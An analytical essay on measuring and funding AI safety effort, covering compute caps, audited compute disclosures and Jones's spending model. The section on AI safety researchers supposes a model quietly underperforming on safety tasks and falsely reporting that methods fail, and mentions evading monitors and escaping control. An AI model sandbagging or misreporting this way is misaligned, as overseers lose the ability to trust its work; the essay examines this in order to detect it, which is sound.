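The people who have thought hardest about classifying compute want to limit some of it. Several proposals for slowing AI development would cap the compute that companies may use to improve their models. Such a cap requires a rule for deciding which work it covers.

The simplest rule would be to count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, acknowledge that this rule would meet all their requirements: cutting the total would slow progress, experts would agree on what the rule covered, and companies couldn't escape it by describing their work differently. They still make exceptions so that companies can spend the remaining compute on safety and outsiders keep access to AI models. Outside access spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

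Westover and Sheffield keep these exceptions narrow because they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than let a company label work that improves its models as something else. They don't much mind how the rule treats work that uses very little compute. They suggest that if the boundary proves too hard to police, dropping the exceptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development could make it easier.

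The AI Futures Project takes a similar approach in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which counts compute as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This covers training more capable models, running experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering data, and using AI agents for any of these jobs.

The group wants to restrict more than the largest training runs, even though those are easier to notice than thousands of small experiments. Lifland (2026) explains why in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. If companies delayed their big runs but kept improving their methods, unused improvements would pile up, and models could improve very suddenly once the runs resumed. Rivals could also steal the better methods in the meantime.

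A rule designed to limit the speed of AI development will usually undercount safety work. For example, a team might stop models from cheating on programming tests. Customers want this, and evidence on reward hacking suggests it can also prevent worse misbehaviour. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count the project as safety if its purpose was to reduce harm, but Dean and Larsen would count it as capabilities if it also made the model a better programmer.

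Dean and Larsen's choice is reasonable for a speed limit, because a model's speed doesn't depend on what its makers intended. As a measure of safety effort, it gives a minimum, much like Anthropic's 6%. A company's total safety effort lies between that minimum and a figure that includes everything with a safety benefit, and the gap could be several times the minimum.

### Could outsiders check a company's figures?

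Anthropic calls compute one of the easiest inputs to AI research to verify (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An inspector can count chips and find out how long they ran, but it's harder to find out what the computing was for.

The AI Futures Project proposes "verified compute allocation disclosures", in which companies regularly report how they use their compute and an outside auditor checks the reports. In Dean and Larsen's version, a company would first log every job it runs, with the type of chip, the time used and the person responsible. For research jobs, the log would also include the code and data. The company would then convert time on different chips into a common unit, since newer chips do more work per hour. People and AI systems would sort the jobs into categories, and the company would publish the total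 for each, perhaps every two weeks.

The proposal comes with two charts. Their numbers are invented examples, not measurements of any company.

| Use of compute | Example without a limit | Example with compute moved away from capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
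| Research with hardly any effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the first example, research with hardly any effect on capabilities is 4 ÷ 68, or about 6%, of all research. This is so close to Anthropic's figure that Dean and Larsen may well have based the example on it. The 6% shouldn't be treated as a second measurement.

The second example moves less compute to safety than it may appear to. Capabilities work falls by 46 percentage points, of which 32 go to customers, 7 to classifiers and only 7 to other research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capabilities research. Customer use isn't neutral either, since the revenue can buy chips for later training.

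Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping capabilities compute at 15% from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration in AI by about a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. They also say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the plan.

### How a company could relabel its research

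Relabeling a small share of research can greatly change the reported safety effort, even if the work stays the same. If the company in the first example reclassified 4 percentage points of capabilities research as other research, the capabilities share would fall only from 64% to 60%, but the share for other research would double from 4% to 8%.

A company can misclassify capabilities work as safety work without lying. Many projects have more than one purpose, and a manager who knows that safety work is exempt will naturally describe a project by its safety benefits. Dean and Larsen recognise this danger, and would require companies to state that they aren't doing this.

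They also want each report to describe around 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If 10% of the compute reported outside that category actually went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. At 2%, the chance would be about 45%. The sample helps only if the descriptions are honest and detailed enough for a reader to recognise capabilities work.

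A company might also do the research on compute that auditors don't know about, which Lifland distinguishes from misleading them about compute they can see. He also describes how a company could exploit the exemption for customers by having a publicly released model do AI research through what looks like an ordinary customer account, then bringing the results back into the company.

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version of their scheme couldn't reliably verify a slowdown. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to deceive them. If this means 6% of a company's total compute, the error could exceed the 4% for other research in the first example. Auditors could confirm that a company had cut capabilities research from 64% to 19%, but they couldn't tell whether safety research got 2% or 8%.

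Secrecy makes this harder, because the companies have good reasons not to publish their code or describe their most promising experiments, and an outsider would need both to judge a disputed label. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company said it had removed information that could help other AI developers, but METR could at least disclose that its conclusions relied on redacted evidence. An auditor of compute would need a similar right to disclose redactions. Two easier checks are in 박정환's summary, which says that outside verification of the compute figure requires published definitions of the categories and a repeat of the classification on a random sample.

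Even weakly enforced disclosure would encourage executives to check the numbers before signing a report, especially if a false statement could lead to penalties. It would also let outsiders follow one company's figures over time. A rise in the safety share from 6% to 12% under unchanged definitions would be informative even if neither number was exactly right. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks covered by California's law SB 53, then moving to reports with real liability, such as financial filings.

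### AI systems as safety researchers

How much safety research a lab gets from its compute increasingly depends on how well AI systems do the research. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which a team of Claude agents worked on the open alignment problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This is a small version of the problem people would face in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

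The experiment scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, for example, a method that raised the strong model to 70 under weak supervision would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute.

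At that price, $1 million would pay for about 55 such projects. But Anthropic notes that the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People had also done an important part of the work by choosing the problem and writing the scoring rules. The agents could try an idea, see the score and try again, but researchers have no comparable score for whether a model is hiding its aims.

The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will speed up most kinds of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for safety research, mainly because capabilities research has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new ideas. The author spent only about a week on the forecast and stresses its uncertainty. Suggestions for narrowing the gap include better benchmarks for safety research and special access to companies' tools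 for safety researchers.

In Anthropic's July figures, safety had a larger share of AI-driven research than of research as a whole. These figures don't necessarily contradict the forecast, which is about how much AI helps rather than where it is working. An agent can use a lot of compute on a safety problem without making progress.

An AI model assigned to safety research may not be trying very hard. Suppose a lab gives a model matched pairs of coding tasks, described as safety research in one version and capabilities research in the other, and the model completes 20% of the graded items in the safety versions and 30% in the capabilities versions, without ever mentioning that it is holding back.

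A model might behave like this because some safety research looks unethical out of context. For example, researchers may train a model to evade monitors so that they can build better monitors. Openly refusing would harm the research much less than quietly doing it badly, because the staff would know to explain the task or use another model.

At those rates, the lab would need 1.5 times as much compute to complete as many items in the safety versions as in the capabilities versions. If the same were true of all its safety research, spending 6% of its research compute on safety would produce only as much as 4% would otherwise. In practice the loss would probably be smaller, because much safety research wouldn't be affected. The loss would be concentrated in work such as training models to misbehave and testing whether they can escape control, which few researchers publish on.

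If a model falsely reports that a promising method doesn't work, the wasted compute may be the smaller harm. Researchers may abandon the method, which would leave them worse off than if they hadn't run the experiment. The chip-hours would still be logged as safety research, so an auditor could confirm every job, chip and label and yet overestimate how much safety research the company was getting.

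A lab could look for this problem by testing each new model on matched tasks with gradable answers before relying on it for safety research. If the lab found a gap, it could give the affected tasks to a different model, though that model might be less capable. Open-ended research would be much harder to check this way, because when a model reports that an idea failed, often nobody knows whether a more willing researcher would have made it work.

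## How much safety effort would be enough?

The world should spend more on AI safety if the next dollar would avoid more than a dollar's worth of harm. Safety's small share of AI spending, probably 1% or 2% in 2025, doesn't prove that it would. Households spend far more on heating than on smoke alarms, but that doesn't mean they need more alarms, because a tenth alarm would prevent hardly any harm even though the first prevents a lot.

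American government agencies value preventing one expected death at about $10 million, known as the value of a statistical life. If an AI disaster would kill all 340 million Americans, preventing it is worth $3.4 quadrillion by that measure, without counting deaths elsewhere. An extra $1 billion would then pay for itself if it lowered the chance of the disaster by just one in 3.4 million. But nobody can measure a change that small, or show that a particular billion dollars would achieve anything.

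The mathematician Gowers (2026) makes an argument with the same gap in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* He had joined the advisory panel of an institute that the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman set up to get mathematicians working on AI safety. Gowers writes that if the mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. The multiplication is right, but the 0.1% is a supposition. Tsimerman thinks something like a treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more.

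### Jones's calculation

The best-known attempt to estimate how much to spend on AI safety is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). He points out that at $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American income of about $85,000 a year, measured as GDP per person. Because this spending would protect the rest of a person's life, it could reasonably be spread over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives, at 5% to 10% of income a year. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, mostly by limiting their economic activity, in response to a risk of death of about 0.3%.

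The $10 million figure comes largely from how people trade money against small risks, for example by accepting higher pay for a dangerous job. It can't simply be scaled up to large risks, because hardly anyone could pay $1 million to avoid a 10% risk. Jones's model partly allows for this by assuming that each further loss of income hurts more than the last.

The model also needs an assumption about what safety spending achieves. Let *δ* be the risk if society spends nothing, *φ* the fraction of it that spending could ever remove, and *ξ* the fraction of that removable risk that a whole year's GDP would eliminate. After society has spent *Y* years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is

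(1 − *φ*)*δ* + *φδ*(1 − *ξ*)^*Y*.

This assumes diminishing returns. If *ξ* is one half, spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, and spending a second year's GDP removes only another quarter. In the baseline, *δ* is 1%, *φ* and *ξ* are both one half, the danger arrives in ten years, and people care only about themselves. Jones calculates that people in this case should spend 15.8% of GDP every year.

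| Change from the baseline | Jones's best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| 5 years left instead of 10 | 16.9% |
| 20 years left | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

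Making safety spending more effective can raise or lower the amount worth spending. If spending barely reduces the risk, there is little point in doing much of it, but if it works very well, a society can remove most of the risk for less money. More time lowers the annual share because society can spread the same total over more years.

The best amount can also be zero. In Jones's approximation this happens when

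*ξ* × years left × value of the removable risk < 1,

with the value measured in years of income. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If spending were five times less effective, the result would be 0.6, and if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would be 0.3. A selfish society should then spend nothing. Jones also ran the model with 10 million random combinations of inputs, including risks from 0% to 2%. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP, but a third of the combinations gave zero.

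### A problem with the arithmetic

These shares look much too high. Someone who gives up 15.8% of an $85,000 income for ten years pays about $134,000. In Jones's baseline, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million.

The cause seems to be a mix-up of units. The equation behind the 15.8% compares ten years of safety spending with only one year of lost consumption. If we count all ten years and keep Jones's other inputs, the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and every row of the table except the last falls to zero.

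After the correction, heavy spending is still justified, but only if the risk is higher. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the best amount to spend is about 8% of GDP, and at 10% it is about 16%. Many people who worry about AI think the risk is at least that high, so Jones's broad conclusion may hold under their estimates even though his baseline doesn't support it.

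How much the first few billion dollars would achieve matters at least as much as the size of the risk. Jones also gives a rough lower bound for the ratio of safety spending to consumption, which doesn't use the formula above:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

The 0.01 means that a 1% increase in safety spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level, and 180 is the value of a life in years of consumption. Spread over ten years, the bound falls to about 0.18%, or roughly $50 billion a year for the United States. That is still about 50 times what the whole world spent on AI safety in 2025, by a fair guess.

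The two methods give different answers because the rough one assumes that spending is most productive when there is very little of it. At $1 billion a year, an extra dollar reduces risk about 80 times as much under the rough method as under the full model. The rough method is probably more realistic here, since researchers tend to do some cheap and useful things first. But nobody has measured the 0.01, and it could easily be ten times too high or too low.

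### Counting other people

Jones's main calculation deliberately assumes people are selfish, to show that spending on safety doesn't require an unusual moral outlook. A later extension adds concern for strangers alive today, estimated from what a country spends on life-saving foreign aid. A country that gives up income to protect foreigners from malaria should presumably also value protecting them from AI, and safety work could protect all eight billion people at once. The extension raises the rough estimate from 1.8% of GDP to about 4%. That 4% falls to about 0.4% if it needs the same correction for time.

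Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. They contrast this approach with longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh very heavily in today's decisions. One prominent longtermist argument would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now, and democratic governments can't base policy on that. Cost-benefit analysis is easier to defend to voters, but it still requires evidence that the spending would work. The correction to Jones's baseline shows how much depends on that evidence.

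### How much would extra compute help?

A frontier lab has to decide how to divide its chips, so money is an awkward measure of its safety effort. In the first of Gan's models to include customers, a single lab initially uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts.

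Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which lowers the danger at every later moment:

danger = danger without safety knowledge × e^(−*S*).

Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the danger from then on. If the lab uses a share *s* of its compute for safety, *S* grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½√(*s* ÷ 5%)).

The first term in the brackets is learning that happens without dedicated compute, for example from studying models in use. The square root makes returns diminish, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

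Gan then asks how much compute the lab could move from customers to safety if customers may lose at most 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months. At a constant rate, the lab could raise safety's share to 14.8%. That would nearly triple safety's compute but speed up learning by only 36%. By the end of the period, *S* would be about 2.1 instead of 1.55, making the danger at that point 43% lower.

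The lab does better to concentrate safety compute near the beginning, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later. With the same loss to customers, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the chance starts lower. In both cases the extra compute removes about half of the danger added up over the whole period.

Those results depend on assumed inputs. As in Gan's race model, the 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's example, as does the judgment that strict precautions would lower it to 40%. Gan interprets these precautions as a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause produces that drop. The model therefore assumes that safety researchers make rapid progress when they have time. If nobody knows how to align such systems and a year of work wouldn't change that, extra compute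 would achieve much less.

Whether the extra compute should come from customers alone depends on what happens to the chips that capability research no longer needs after the 18 months. If customers could use all of them immediately, slowing research would delay a large benefit, so it's better to take the compute from customers now. If customers could use none of them, delay would do little harm, and some of the compute should come from capability research too. The answer changes when customers would end up with about 64% of the compute.

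The calculation also gets harder if safety work makes models more capable. Suppose the extra safety research shortened the 18 months to 16. *S* would then reach only about 1.9, losing roughly two-fifths of the extra protection at the endpoint. But something could go wrong in fewer months, and customers would get better models sooner, so the overall effect could be good or bad. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing a lab's safety share before anyone knows how productive safety research is, unless this kind of spillover is possible. Learning more first is then worthwhile, because spillovers change how much safety compute the regulator can reasonably require.

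### Is a third the right share?

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers called for companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's reported 6% of research compute for safety is less than a fifth of that, but it is based on a much narrower definition than "safety and ethical use", which could include a lot of ordinary product testing as well as research on fairness.

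The one-third figure seems to reflect a judgment about priorities rather than a calculation. Making safety spending comparable to capabilities spending sounds reasonable for a dangerous technology, but the best share depends on what the extra work would achieve. Nothing in Gan's model makes a third special either. If the lab kept 50% of its compute for capability research and raised safety to 25%, safety would be a third of all research. Safety research would have five times its original compute and progress 62% faster, while customers would lose about a quarter of their service. Whether that's worth it depends on the danger and on how much one values the service.

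A simple fraction is easy for outsiders to remember and for companies to plan for, and a lab can't use a disputed estimate of the risk of catastrophe as an excuse to do nothing. But a third is better understood as a bargaining position or a starting point for regulation than as an estimate of how much effort is enough.

### What other industries spend

Supporters of a large share sometimes point to industries that spend heavily on safety. Drug development looks like the strongest example, but most of the money spent on human trials pays for testing whether drugs work as well as whether they are safe. In 2016, Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen estimated that companies spent about $1.4 billion for each new drug approved, including the cost of failures, and that about 70% of it went on trials in people. The early trials, which mainly look for dangerous effects, cost far less than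 the late ones. A comparable AI figure would include tests of whether a model can write working software.

In aviation, the answer depends even more on what counts as safety spending. The part of the US Federal Aviation Administration that certifies aircraft and inspects airlines costs the equivalent of less than 1% of the airlines' revenue. Air traffic control costs several times as much, but it keeps flights on time as well as preventing collisions. Maintenance makes up roughly a tenth of an airline's costs, though an airline would do much of it anyway to keep its planes flying.

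The US nuclear regulator has a budget of a little under $1 billion a year, about 4% of what it costs to run the country's reactors. This leaves out most of the safety effort, such as containment buildings, backup cooling systems, guards and operator training, which plant owners pay for as part of building and running their plants.

Depending on the definition, safety's share of spending in these industries could be below 1% or well over half. None of these figures shows what AI companies should spend. The rules for medicines offer a more useful lesson. A drug company has to pay for its own trials and can't sell the drug until regulators accept the results, so nobody needs to guess the right percentage in advance.

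### What AI researchers think

If nobody can calculate the answer, one option is to ask AI researchers how likely a disaster is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The mean was 9%.

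They also asked more directly about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Each respondent got one of three versions of the question, chosen at random.

| Cause and time limit in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| People's inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

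Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together, yet it got a higher median. The difference shows that wording matters and that researchers don't have precise probabilities in mind. Grace and colleagues cite another survey, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put. Those who had first seen the odds of some rare events gave much lower estimates.

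Researchers' forecasts about their own field are also hard to reconcile with one another. Their combined answers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the same chance of doing every job that way only by 2116, even though jobs consist of tasks. This should lower confidence in the 5%, though it doesn't show whether 5% is too low or too high.

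70% of respondents thought that society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it had at the time. Adding work on bias to the examples of safety research didn't significantly change the result. But "higher" could mean 10% more or a hundred times more, and respondents may have had very different ideas of how much research was already being done. Just over half called Russell's version of the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, but they generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

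A larger survey seems to contradict this picture. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found that when researchers were asked for their single biggest worry, only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation were all more common answers. 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

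The two results are compatible. A researcher can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening, and think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks overall. But O'Donovan and colleagues' result is a good reason not to describe researchers as preoccupied with extinction just because they gave a number when asked.

Both surveys could have attracted unrepresentative respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4%. (The paper's 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the survey.) AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey and defends it in its *FAQ* by pointing out that it paid people to take part and didn't mention risk in the invitation. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5%, so that figure probably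 wasn't caused by worried people being more eager to respond. But people who had hardly thought about the question may not have answered it well. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but had not yet published the results when it wrote the FAQ.

Opinion may have shifted since 2023, when about 35% of respondents said slower AI progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future and 38% said faster progress would. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The surveys asked different questions, so the size of any shift is uncertain.

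In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another group of experts estimated what more effort might achieve. The 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They thought that, if the world carried on as usual, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With "pragmatic mitigations", they thought only five did, including cyberattacks, unemployment and the concentration of power. So these experts think feasible measures would help a great deal. But the mitigations include more than research, and $100 billion in losses is far from extinction, so the result is weak evidence about the value of another alignment grant.

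### Could the field use much more money?

One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion. At $1 million per researcher, that would pay for 290,000 people, in a field that had perhaps 1,100 to 1,400 in 2025. If the field doubled every year, it would take nearly eight years to reach that size, most of the time Jones's baseline allows. Long before then, funders would be paying for weaker projects, and experienced researchers would spend much of their time training newcomers.

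This is a good reason not to multiply research grants by a hundred next year, but it's less persuasive against safety spending in general, because research is only one way to spend the money. Governments could also pay for secure data centres, better defences against hacking, chips for AI systems that do safety research, and stocks of protective equipment for an engineered pandemic.

A country could also give up a percentage of GDP for safety by slowing AI development. Most of the 4% that Americans gave up during the pandemic was work and shopping that didn't happen, rather than money spent on research. Accepting less powerful AI for a few years would likewise reduce output, even if nobody hired more researchers.

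However, delay can also lead to more deaths. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths, or about 0.07% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. In an earlier model, Jones found that a society might rationally accept quite a large risk of extinction if AI greatly reduced mortality. *The AI Dilemma*, a forum post that extends that model, shows that the case for accepting such risks is weaker if the economy can also grow without advanced AI. The deaths from delay are a reason not to slow down, but they are hardly an objection to safety research that a company can do while it develops its next model.

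Even if AI will probably turn out fine, the current safety effort may not be enough. Suppose the chance of a disaster that kills everyone is only 0.1%. Spending an extra $1 billion would still be worth it to Americans if it removed 1/3,400 of that risk.

Optimists have a better argument where companies would do the useful work anyway. If a lab would have done the same research six months later, a grant only speeds it up by six months. The grant achieves much more if no lab would ever have done the work. This suggests that a funder should worry less about total effort and more about which work wouldn't happen without the money.
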